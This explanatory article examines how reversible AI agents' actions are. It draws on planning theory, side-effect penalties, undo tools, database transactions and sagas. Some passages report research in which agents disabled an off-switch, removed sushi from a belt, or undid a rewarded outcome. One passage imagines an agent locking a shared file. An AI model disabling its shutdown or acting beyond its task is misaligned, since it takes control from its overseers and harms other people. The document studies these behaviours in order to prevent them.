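# Degrees of reversibility in the actions of AI agents

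## AI agents, their actions and the idea of correcting mistakes afterwards

An AI agent's action is reversible to the extent that someone can undo its effects afterwards. Software has had undo commands for decades, but an agent's actions often have effects outside the software, such as spending money, changing records that other people rely on, or telling somebody something. People who call such an action "reversible" may mean that it can be undone, that undoing it doesn't take too much money or effort, or that somebody will fix the problem before anyone gets hurt. An action can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

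### Agents, tool calls and principals

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a workable one in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adds that an agent carries out multi-step plans with observable side effects, unlike a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Most current agents are built around a large language model running in a loop. The model reads the task and what has happened so far, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again.

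A tool call is a single request by the agent to a program or service to read or change something, such as to open a spreadsheet or cancel a reservation. The language model only produces text; the software around it turns some of that text into a command, runs the command and passes the result back. Anthropic treats tool calls as the basic units of agent behaviour and sampled 998,481 of them from its customers' traffic, nearly half of which were for software engineering. The company acknowledges that examining calls one at a time does not show how actions build up into longer sequences. For example, deleting a file may be disastrous unless the agent has just copied it.

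The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and with whose authority the agent acts. The term comes from law, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a legal definition under which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions carry weight, from third parties, whose interests count but who do not direct the agent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) assesses reversibility by what the principal could restore with the authority and recovery tools it already has. For example, an office manager can restore an old version of a file on the company's drive but cannot access a client's inbox.

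Users can check an agent's work before or after each action, and with experience they move towards checking afterwards. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users must approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the default settings to their taste. By the time a user interrupts, some actions have often already taken effect, so this kind of supervision works only to the extent that those effects can be repaired.

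### Four actions in one morning

Suppose that a small company runs an office agent. Its principal is the office manager, who has given it access to the shared drive, the travel account, the customer database and the mail system. In one morning the agent does four things, all of them mistakes:

- It edits a shared file, replacing figures that colleagues also use.
- It cancels a hotel booking, and the hotel charges a fee.
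- It deletes a customer database, of which the company has a backup.
- It emails a confidential price list to the wrong client.

The office is invented, but the actions are ordinary. Zhai and colleagues use very similar ones to explain their classification: creating and deleting a file, cancelling a ticket for a fee, sending a correction after an email, and deleting unique data that has no backup. No tool malfunctions in any of the four cases. The mail system delivers the email exactly as the agent asked, and the mistake is in the agent's request.

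Most of the people affected by an agent's mistake are not its principal. A colleague may already have copied the wrong figures into a report, a traveller may have nowhere to sleep, and the customers in the database never gave the agent any instructions.

### Why forgetting an action does not undo it

World state is everything outside the agent that its actions can change, including files, bank balances and what other people know. It is separate from the agent's working memory, which is the record of instructions, results and reasoning that the model reads before it chooses the next action. Zhai and colleagues call this memory the epistemic state and point out that a developer can always roll it back by cutting the record off at an earlier point. World state can be rolled back only partly, and how far depends on what the agent did. They give the example of a delivered email, which even a better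 planner cannot unsend.

Products for building and running agents separate restoring a session from undoing its effects on external systems. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), for example, has a rewind feature that undoes part of a session. If a user makes requests A, B and C and then rewinds to before B, the session's own stored data return to their state after A. The log still holds B and C, but the system leaves them out of the model's next input, so the model "effectively forgets" them, as ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents* puts it. If a tool has changed an external system in the meantime, the developer is responsible for restoring it. If request B had sent the price list, the agent would have no trace of the email in its memory after the rewind, but the client would still have the prices.

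According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind menu lets the user return the conversation, the files, or both to an earlier state. Rewinding the files does not reverse changes that the agent made by running shell commands, and it usually misses edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, written for developers who build on the same software, describes a rewind command that restores files on disk but leaves the conversation unchanged, so the agent's memory still contains edits that have been undone.

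Erasing the memory can make matters worse, because an agent with no record of an action may carry it out again. The office agent, rewound to nine o'clock and given the same request, could send the price list to the same wrong address again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a paper on saving and restarting agents, describes Crab, a recovery system that gives a restored agent stored copies of earlier responses so that it does not repeat completed actions. The paper also cites ACRFence, a defence against attackers who provoke such repeats. ACRFence keeps its own record of irreversible tool effects and checks it when an agent restarts from an earlier point.

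*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and run for long periods, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. Rollback of any kind was the rarest capability in the systems surveyed, and rollback of outside effects was rarer still. One reason is that the system has to record, when it acts, what it would need to find and reverse the effect later. Few systems do this, and nobody can add the record afterwards. For example, if an agent sends a price list to the wrong client, the manager has to find out which client received it before asking them to delete it.

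### Reversibility, severity and probability

The reversibility of a mistake is easy to confuse with its severity, which is how much harm it does, and with its likelihood.

A permanent effect can be trivial. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. If permanence alone made an effect important, every effect would be important. An email with a spelling mistake cannot be unsent, but nobody minds. Sunstein describes two other things that might make irreversibility matter, namely the value of keeping options open while the future is uncertain and the distinctive or even unique character of some losses. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible Loss*, addresses the objection that the notion is empty if all processes are irreversible, and offers a conception meant to avoid it. Spiekermann also gives keeping options open as one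 reason to avoid some irreversible losses. On that reasoning, deleting the only copy of a customer database is more serious than sending a misspelled email because it ends everything the company might later have done with the data.

A reversible effect can still do great damage while it lasts. If the company takes three hours to restore its database completely from the backup, the staff cannot look up orders during that time. If an agent in a hospital deleted the medication records, a patient might receive the wrong dose before the hospital restored them, even if it recovered every record. Waghmare and Sufi say explicitly that an action that someone can later make up for may still cause serious harm first, and they do not offer their reversibility ratings as a replacement for judging severity.

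The probability of a mistake is also separate from its reversibility. If an agent picks the wrong client only once in ten thousand emails, the price list it misdirects is still as hard to get back as it would be if the mistake were common. Waghmare and Sufi's ratings leave out likelihood because they describe what follows if a call succeeds as requested.

Published rules differ in how they separate probability, severity and reversibility. Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the law's high-risk category. It has separate entries for evidence that harm has happened or is likely, the potential extent of the harm, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists probability on its own but treats reversibility as part of severity. There is a case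 for this, because harm that nobody can stop usually ends up being greater. But a combined judgement hides which remedy would help. A backup makes the deletion easier to reverse but does not help the people who need the records during the outage, whereas narrower permissions would have kept the agent away from the database. Even the AI Act links severity and reversibility in the most serious cases, because it does not let an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights count as easily reversible, whatever technical fix is available.

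### Tolerating mistakes that someone will correct

If mistakes can sometimes be repaired, perhaps people can live with an AI system that makes them. The best-known version of this idea comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Low stakes alignment*, he describes a situation in which any single mistake does little damage, and people keep monitoring and retraining the system so that its behaviour changes before the mistakes add up to something serious. Under those conditions, only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters.

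Christiano calls this a low-stakes setting and also states it mathematically as a limit on total loss. He wanted to make a research problem manageable by letting researchers work on giving an AI system the right objective without also having to guarantee that it never fails badly in a situation nobody foresaw.

"Correction" in this argument mainly means changing the system, not repairing what it did. Suppose the office agent occasionally puts a wrong figure into the shared file, and the company retrains it every week. About a week's worth of wrong figures can build up before the new training takes effect, and someone can then fix them. But if the agent has leaked the price list, retraining only makes another leak less likely and cannot undo the first. The argument therefore needs a limit on how much damage a few actions can do before retraining takes effect. Christiano assumes such a limit,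 supposing that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, and that their behaviour changes before anything "irreversibly bad" happens.

Christiano also says that low stakes in each decision do not make the system safe as a whole. If people do not understand what the system is doing, they will not recognise its mistakes or correct them, and things could get steadily worse through many small steps.

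### Three senses of "reversible"

How much protection the low-stakes idea gives depends on what "irreversibly" rules out. The word "reversible" has at least these three senses:

- An action is *reversible in principle* if some sequence of later actions would restore the earlier state, whatever it costs and however long it takes.
- It is *reversible at acceptable cost* if someone can reach the earlier state, or an accepted equivalent, at a known and bounded cost.
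- It is *reversed before harm* if someone notices it and undoes it before its effects hurt anyone.

Whether an action can be reversed before it causes harm depends on the circumstances as well as on the kind of action. For example, there may be time to reverse a deletion made on a quiet Sunday, but not if the same deletion happens on a Monday morning.

Whether each of the four actions in the office is reversible depends on the sense used. The deleted database is reversible in principle because the backup exists, and reversible at acceptable cost if the company knows what a restore takes and can bear it, but it is not reversed before harm if the outage makes a customer miss an urgent delivery. The cancelled booking can be restored for the hotel's fee, but only while the room is still free. Restoring an old copy of the shared file, which looks like the easiest action to reverse, can erase other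 people's later work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored an old copy of a file that a second person had since edited, the restore wiped out that person's work in all four of their test files.

Specialists disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Anthropic, which estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, gives an email to a customer as its example. None of them thinks the message can be taken back, but they disagree about whether a correction is enough.

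## Reversible in principle

In the weakest sense, an action is reversible if a way back exists. The most exact definition of this sense comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A planner describes the world with a list of variables, such as whether a window is open, closed or broken, and a state gives every variable a value. Each action has preconditions, which determine when it is possible, and effects, which change some of the values. An action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads from the state it produces back to the state before it.

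Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) point out that knowing which actions are reversible helps a planner detect dead ends early. A dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call reversible actions safe because they never lead into a dead end unless the agent was already in one. "Safe" here does not rule out harm that occurs before the original state is restored, as in the earlier example of a hospital's medication records.

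### A way back that nobody can find

An action may be reversible even when nobody can tell which steps would reverse it. Med and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin. If the coin showed heads before the toss, someone can restore heads by tossing it until heads comes up again, and the same goes for tails. Planners call such an action *universally* reversible, because a way back exists from every state in which the action is possible. An action is *uniformly* reversible if one procedure works for all the states in question. The coin toss has no such procedure, because the instructions would have to include when to stop, and a coin lying on a table does not show which side was up before.

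*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on a general test for this problem from Med and colleagues. If an action changes a variable and its preconditions do not fix that variable's earlier value, different earlier states can lead to the same later state, and no single procedure can guarantee a return to the right one. For example, if the office agent sets a price to €40, the database looks the same whether the old price was €35 or €38. Somebody can type in either number, but they need a record to know which one is correct.

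The definition of "reversible in principle" is useful only if it requires that the information needed to undo an action still exists somewhere, even if it is hard to get. Without that requirement, almost any deletion of data would count as reversible. If a company deleted its customer database and had no backup, some sequence of keystrokes would still reproduce every record exactly, but nobody would know that sequence.

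### Ways back that might fail

Actions meant to undo an earlier action can themselves go wrong. Med and colleagues therefore distinguish weak reversibility, where the agent has a chance of undoing every outcome, from strong reversibility, where some policy (a rule for choosing the next action in each state) guarantees it. In their example, airing a room opens both the window and the door. The agent can close them again, but closing the window might break it, and no available action repairs a broken window, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the agent also has a way to close the window that cannot break it but works only when the door is shut, airing the room becomes strongly reversible from a state in which both were closed, because the agent can shut the door first and then safely close the window.

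In this example, shutting the door can also fail and leave it open, but the agent can try again. The guarantee depends on what planners call fairness, the assumption that if an agent repeats an action indefinitely, every possible outcome eventually occurs. Canonaco and colleagues describe a shopping agent that places an order and then wants the item back in its cart. It cancels or returns the order, searches for the item and adds it again. If the item has become unavailable, adding it fails and the agent searches again. Under fairness the agent eventually succeeds, but the number of attempts it needs has no limit. Fairness is a strong assumption about a shop, since a discontinued item may never come back.

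Canonaco and colleagues applied their tests to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found at least a possible way back for 900 of them. For 383 of the 900, they found a guaranteed way back with a finite worst case. For another 506, the only guaranteed way back they found could require repeating steps without limit. They also proved 158 actions irreversible from every state and could not classify 813. These proportions are weak evidence about actions in general, because 504 of the 506 came from a single planning problem. But the results do show that an eventual return can be guaranteed even when there is no limit on the effort it may take.

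An agent's tool is usually more general than a single planning action. "Delete file X" is a template that covers every file, and planning researchers call such a template an action schema. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extended the definitions of reversibility to schemas and found that some of the resulting problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance.

### Measuring what an agent can still reach

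In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, researchers express reversibility as whether the agent can still reach the old state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room, without having to list every possible kind of damage. They define the reachability of state y from state x as:

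R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᴺ

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y, however many steps it takes. This matches "reversible in principle". If γ is below 1, routes with more steps count for less.

The simplest penalty for irreversible changes is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is a baseline state chosen for comparison. With γ at 1, an action that makes the baseline impossible to reach gets the maximum penalty of 1 however much it destroys, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of reachability over all n possible states z:

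RR(s; s′) = (1/n) × the sum over all z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Suppose that a world contains only two files, each of which either exists or doesn't, so there are four states. The baseline is the state with both files, from which the agent can reach all four. If it deletes the first file and no copy exists, it can no longer reach the two states that contain that file, so the penalty is 2/4. If it deletes both, it can no longer reach three of the states. With γ at 1, the two penalties are:

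| What the agent does | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes one file, no copy | 1 | 0.50 |
| Deletes both files, no copies | 1 | 0.75 |
| Deletes one file, copies of both exist | 0 | 0 |

If γ is 0.99 and restoring a file takes one step, relative reachability in the last row rises to about 0.005, a small penalty for the delay.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in small simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it retrievable. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the short route whichever baseline they used, and agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one. But relative reachability counts all states equally, so in the example above it penalizes deleting a shopping list as much as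 deleting the accounts. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. Their exact calculation is also impractical outside such small worlds, because it compares every pair of states.

### Why the baseline matters

A penalty of this kind depends on the baseline with which the designer compares the current state. If the designer chooses the obvious baseline, the state in which the agent started, the penalty also covers changes that other people make. In another of the grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt doesn't affect how fast it can get there. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi is intact. A (starting-state) baseline therefore penalizes the agent for this loss as though it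 had caused it.

Agents with the relative reachability penalty and this baseline learned to take the sushi away. They scored 0 on a scale from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best behaviour), whereas an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An office agent trained this way would have a reason to lock the shared file to keep colleagues from making changes it couldn't reverse.

A second possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent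 had done nothing.

The preferred baseline in "Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed damage, the method simulates how the world would develop from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent then did nothing. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds. The penalty still depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the penalty would not count coffee that the agent spills in the car.

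### Goals instead of states

Relative reachability includes many states that nobody cares about. Attainable utility preservation, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), uses a set of goals instead. Each goal is a reward function r, and V is the highest total reward that the agent could still obtain on it. For m such functions, the penalty is the average change:

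AU(s; s′) = (1/m) × the sum over all r of |V(s′; r) − V(s; r)|

The attainable utility penalty uses the absolute value of the change in what an agent could achieve, so gains count as well as losses. For example, an agent that gives itself administrator rights does not lose access to any state, so relative reachability does not penalize it. The attainable utility penalty does, because the agent could now achieve more.

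Krakovna and colleagues compared the two versions in a world where the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise turn it off before it reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains left it alone. A designer can count gains or ignore them with either measure, so this is not strictly an advantage of measuring goals over measuring states. Penalizing gains also discourages useful changes. In the sushi and box worlds the two measures did about equally well, so those experiments give little reason to prefer one over the other.

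Other researchers trained agents to estimate reversibility from experience. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists two early examples. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) had the agent learn how well it could return to its starting conditions, and Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated how likely one observation was to come before another. If broken vases always come after intact ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. POLAR checks tool calls by using handwritten rules to look for a sequence that would undo them. Kang and colleagues describe such a sequence as a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that recovery will succeed.

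### Reversible by whom

A planning problem usually has one agent, which can undo a change only through actions available to it. In an office, the person who wants to undo a change may not be the one who can. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for someone*, depending on that party's abilities, values and resources. If a farming community's soil erodes, the loss is irreversible for that community even if the soil could recover over geological time or somebody richer could replace it.

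Pols and Romijn note the point at which the community can no longer reverse a change alone, although a government or an international organisation still could. Companies have a similar point. If the agent removes the office manager's access to the shared drive, the manager cannot restore it, but the IT administrator can in a minute. The change is reversible in principle because somebody can reverse it, but the manager has to wait for the administrator.

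They also observe that one loss can make later losses harder to reverse, because it leaves the people affected with fewer resources. For example, if an agent deletes old backups to free up disk space, people may not miss them that day, but the next accidental deletion could be permanent.

### Which description of the state

If a description of the world includes everything, no action is reversible. Uffink recounts a version of this claim from physics in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*. Max Planck argued that the second law of thermodynamics expresses the irreversibility of all natural processes. Sunstein (2008) concludes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that whether an act is irreversible depends on how someone characterises it. For example, a divorce ends a marriage but doesn't change the fact that the couple were married.

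Pols and Romijn note that one can also argue the opposite, that no change is irreversible because enough time, energy and resources could in principle undo its effects. Neither extreme helps anyone decide whether to let an agent act. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and considers what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

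*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", which is probably the most useful definition for agents' actions. Whether a replacement counts then depends on how much people value function and how much they value having the original. A restored copy of a spreadsheet does everything the original did, so few people would care that it occupies a different part of the disk. A photocopy of a shredded contract may not be enough if the company needs the signed original. Pols and Romijn give sacred groves and ancestral graves as examples of things that communities value for themselves, so no substitute would reverse their loss.

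Function still has to be defined in terms of particular variables, and the choice of variables can determine whether an action counts as reversible. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, the agent can push the box to the right and later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Even this careful move is irreversible if the state includes the agent's position, though it is reversible if the state includes only the box.

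Waghmare and Sufi stated which variables they checked when they tested undo commands in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and SQLite, a small database system. For Git they checked the files, the changes waiting to be saved, the latest saved version and any markers of an unfinished merge, but not Git's internal logs. For SQLite they checked the tables and their contents, but not how SQLite arranges them on disk. They ran 16 scenarios with two sets of test data each, and got the same results when they repeated all 32 observations.

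Undoing an ordinary commit, which is Git's term for saving a version, restored everything that was checked. If the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the same undo command brought back the files but lost the three markers that record that a merge is in progress. Someone who looked only at the files would think the undo had worked. In SQLite, creating a table with automatic row numbering and then deleting it left behind an empty internal table, which is trivial for most purposes but means that the database is not exactly as it was.

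Waghmare and Sufi also typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and tried to get the text back. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated them all. Reopening the closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It recovered nothing from an unsaved rich-text editor in any of the three. If the page had been saving every keystroke locally, the full text came back in all three browsers, even when the researchers opened the address afresh instead of reopening the tab. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the results do not show that Safari is worse in general, and an empty box doesn't prove that the text is gone for good. But a rule that closing a tab is always reversible, or always irreversible, would be wrong in some of these cases.

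### What happens to later work

The planning definition requires only a return to the state before the action, so it does not account for the risk that this return will erase colleagues' later work, as in the shared file example.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three recovery methods in four scenarios on four files that differed in character set and line endings, for 48 observations. The first method restores a complete saved copy, or snapshot. The second restores the snapshot only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit. Each cell in the table covers the four files.

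| Scenario | Restore snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later work erased | Stops, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later work erased | Stops, later work kept | Stops, later work kept |
| No saved copy available | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

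The merge did best, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to make the decision. In those cases the agent's mistake also stayed in the file.

Their database and Git tests had similar results. After someone added a row to a table the agent had created, undoing the agent's work by deleting the table also deleted that row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In Git, after a colleague saved a new version on top of the agent's, the command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and kept the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk. A check for later changes prevented both errors by stopping the undo.

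Waghmare and Sufi chose these small, artificial tests to probe particular claims, and the later edits always came before the undo rather than during it. The tests therefore cannot show how often recovery fails in real offices. But restoring the snapshot met the simple definition exactly and still destroyed people's work. A better target is often the state that would exist if the agent had not made its mistake and everyone else had carried on, which resembles the do-nothing baseline in Krakovna and colleagues' work. That state is harder to work out, because people might have acted differently if they had seen the right figures.

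### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Protecting later work is a separate condition, since a colleague who edits the shared file is not an outside party.

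These requirements are much stricter than reversibility in principle. The office's database meets the first only if the backup is up to date, because last night's copy does not contain this morning's orders. If the missing orders are still in customers' emails, staff could re-enter them, so the deletion remains reversible in principle. The cancelled hotel booking fails the second requirement because only the hotel can reinstate it. The price list fails the third as soon as the client opens the email, even though the company's own copy is unchanged.

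## Reversible at an acceptable cost

An action is reversible at an acceptable cost only if it can be undone at a known and bounded cost. This excludes some actions that are reversible in principle, such as the shopping agent's order, which could take any number of attempts to undo. Undoing an action may produce an accepted equivalent of the earlier state instead of restoring it exactly, so a payment counts as reversible if the recipient refunds it the next day.

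An action can therefore meet the definition in two ways. Restoration returns the affected things to their exact previous state, while compensation makes up for an effect without erasing it. Compensation can be cheaper than restoration. Rebuilding a large database from a backup can take a day of staff time, whereas cancelling a hotel room before the deadline may cost nothing, even though the hotel keeps a record of the booking.

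### What a database can take back

The distinction is much older than AI agents. Database designers group actions into *transactions*, which either take effect completely or leave no effect at all. If a bank's computer fails after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the database uses a log of old values to put the money back. A transaction *commits* when its effects become final and *aborts* when the database removes them. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided actions into three types:

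- *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing if the transaction aborts.
- *Protected* actions, such as changing a database record, are ones that the system can and must undo.
- *Real* actions, such as dispensing cash, are ones that nothing can undo.

The system has to hold a real action back until the transaction commits, so a cash machine would pay out only after the rest of the withdrawal had succeeded. Developers can do the same with an agent's emails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, describes a service that rejects out-of-date proposals at commit time and sends the rest from an outbox that guards against duplicates. Holding an email back helps if the task fails or somebody spots a mistake in time. But the outbox will still send the price list to the wrong client if everything else succeeds and nobody has noticed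 the wrong address.

Once a transaction has committed, the only way to change its effects is to run another one. If an employer has paid someone too little, for example, it makes a second payment for the difference. Gray calls this a compensating transaction and compares it to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter the books but mark the error and add a correcting entry. The employee ends up with the right amount, but the books still show two payments, and the employee was underpaid until the second one arrived.

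### A trip booking that fails halfway

Transactions suit tasks that take a second or two. Databases usually lock the records that a transaction uses until it commits, so that nobody else acts on half-finished changes. A trip can take days to arrange, and an airline cannot lock its seats for that long. Gray pointed out that the airline and the hotel each treat their own booking as a finished transaction, so a travel agent cannot abort a booking and has to cancel it instead.

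Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned this into a general method. A *saga* is a long task divided into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits on its own. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C, for each step that the saga might have to take back. The system then guarantees that one of these two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

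The first sequence completes the task. In the second, the saga stops after step j and compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied sagas to teams of agents built on language models. Their example is a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel in Berlin, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. Suppose that the office agent makes these bookings and finds that the hotel in Cologne is full. With invented prices, the saga runs like this:

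| Step | What the agent does | Payment or refund | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Books the flight to Berlin | Pays $900 | $900 |
| T₂ | Books the Berlin hotel | Pays $600 | $1,500 |
| T₃ | Books the train | Pays $80 | $1,580 |
| T₄ | Tries to book the Cologne hotel and fails | None | $1,580 |
| C₃ | Cancels the train | Gets $70 back | $1,510 |
| C₂ | Cancels the Berlin hotel | Gets $600 back | $910 |
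| C₁ | Cancels the flight | Gets $750 back | $160 |

The saga has kept its guarantee, because no half-finished trip remains, but the company has lost $160 in fees.

Compensation also has to allow for what other people have done since the action. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, the saga adds one, and three other customers then book. Garcia-Molina and Salem explain that the compensating transaction should subtract one, leaving 83, instead of restoring the old figure of 80. This avoids the problem Waghmare and Sufi found with snapshots, which erased colleagues' later work. The method relies on additions and subtractions giving the same total in any order, and Gray noted that nobody knew how far it would generalise.

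Compensating for a step in a saga does not notify people who have already seen that step's result, as Garcia-Molina and Salem note in the published version of their paper. If a colleague in Berlin saw the hotel booking and arranged a meeting around it, somebody has to tell them about the cancellation separately.

A saga can also return to a saved point and carry on from there, which is sometimes cheaper than cancelling everything. Chang and Geng's system records which bookings depend on which, so that it can replan only the affected part of a trip. If another hotel in Cologne costs $40 more than the first, booking it is better than losing $160 and having no trip.

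Chang and Geng tested their system in March 2025 on scheduling puzzles, such as getting wedding guests from an airport to the venue on time. When a traffic alert arrived at 1:00 pm, the model DeepSeek R1 told a driver to set off for the airport, even though the driver had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. This mistake shows why an agent needs a reliable record of what it has already done. Because the tests used puzzles, the results don't show how often real cancellations succeed.

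### When the compensation goes wrong

Some actions have no obvious compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. They think letters and cheques are easier to compensate for, because the sender can post a second letter explaining the problem or ask the bank to stop the payment.

Even when a compensating transaction exists, it may contain a bug or need a file that is missing. The saga can then neither finish nor be cancelled. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing alternative code for such cases or having a programmer fix the fault by hand. Gray's last resort is to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". These precautions are sensible, but when a person has to work out what to do, nobody knows in advance how much effort the reversal will take.

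Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved much of the recovery process out of the agent's own reasoning and into separate software. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally works backwards through the log, calling a compensating tool for each completed step. It looks for compensating tools in the developer's settings and the tools' own descriptions, and asks a language model if it finds nothing there. If there is still no match, RAC treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It could be dangerous for an email tool, which may have no compensating tool because nobody can unsend a message.

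In one test of RAC, a recovery program, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded in two of three runs when it used RAC and in none without recovery software, even when its instructions explained how to recover from failures. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the agent failed all three runs with every method. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, the agents often failed at a task that required only two cancellations, which they had the tools to make.

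Recovery software can also compensate too much. Perera and colleagues could not run Chang and Geng's published code, so they tested a version they had repaired. With no limit on effort, that version replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up on a scheduling task in which machines broke down permanently. In a simulation this wastes only computing time, but if the compensations were real cancellations, each could carry a fee.

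### Four classes of action

In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues applied these ideas to users who change their instructions while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes, according to what it takes to undo an action that conflicts with the new instructions:

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Does not change world state | Reading a file | None |
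| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file | Typically small |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, with a cancellation fee | More than zero |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Deleting unique data without a backup | The agent cannot fully meet the new instructions |

Their central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better model or planner cannot reduce the cost of undoing what the agent has already done. Developers can reduce it only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancel function to a booking service or leaving irreversible steps until last.

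The name of the first class, "idempotent", is misleading, and "read-only" would be safer. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and Zhai and colleagues give this as the formal definition of actions that change nothing. But many idempotent actions change things. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second deletion has no further effect, even though the first removes the file. A developer who sorted tools by this definition would put permanent deletion in the class that never needs undoing.

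The claim about flexibility is also less of a discovery than it sounds. Its formal version states the cost of undoing actions in each of the four classes, as in the table's last column, and each case follows from the definitions. For example, irreversible actions are defined as those that can't be compensated for at an acceptable cost, so it follows that no planner can do so.

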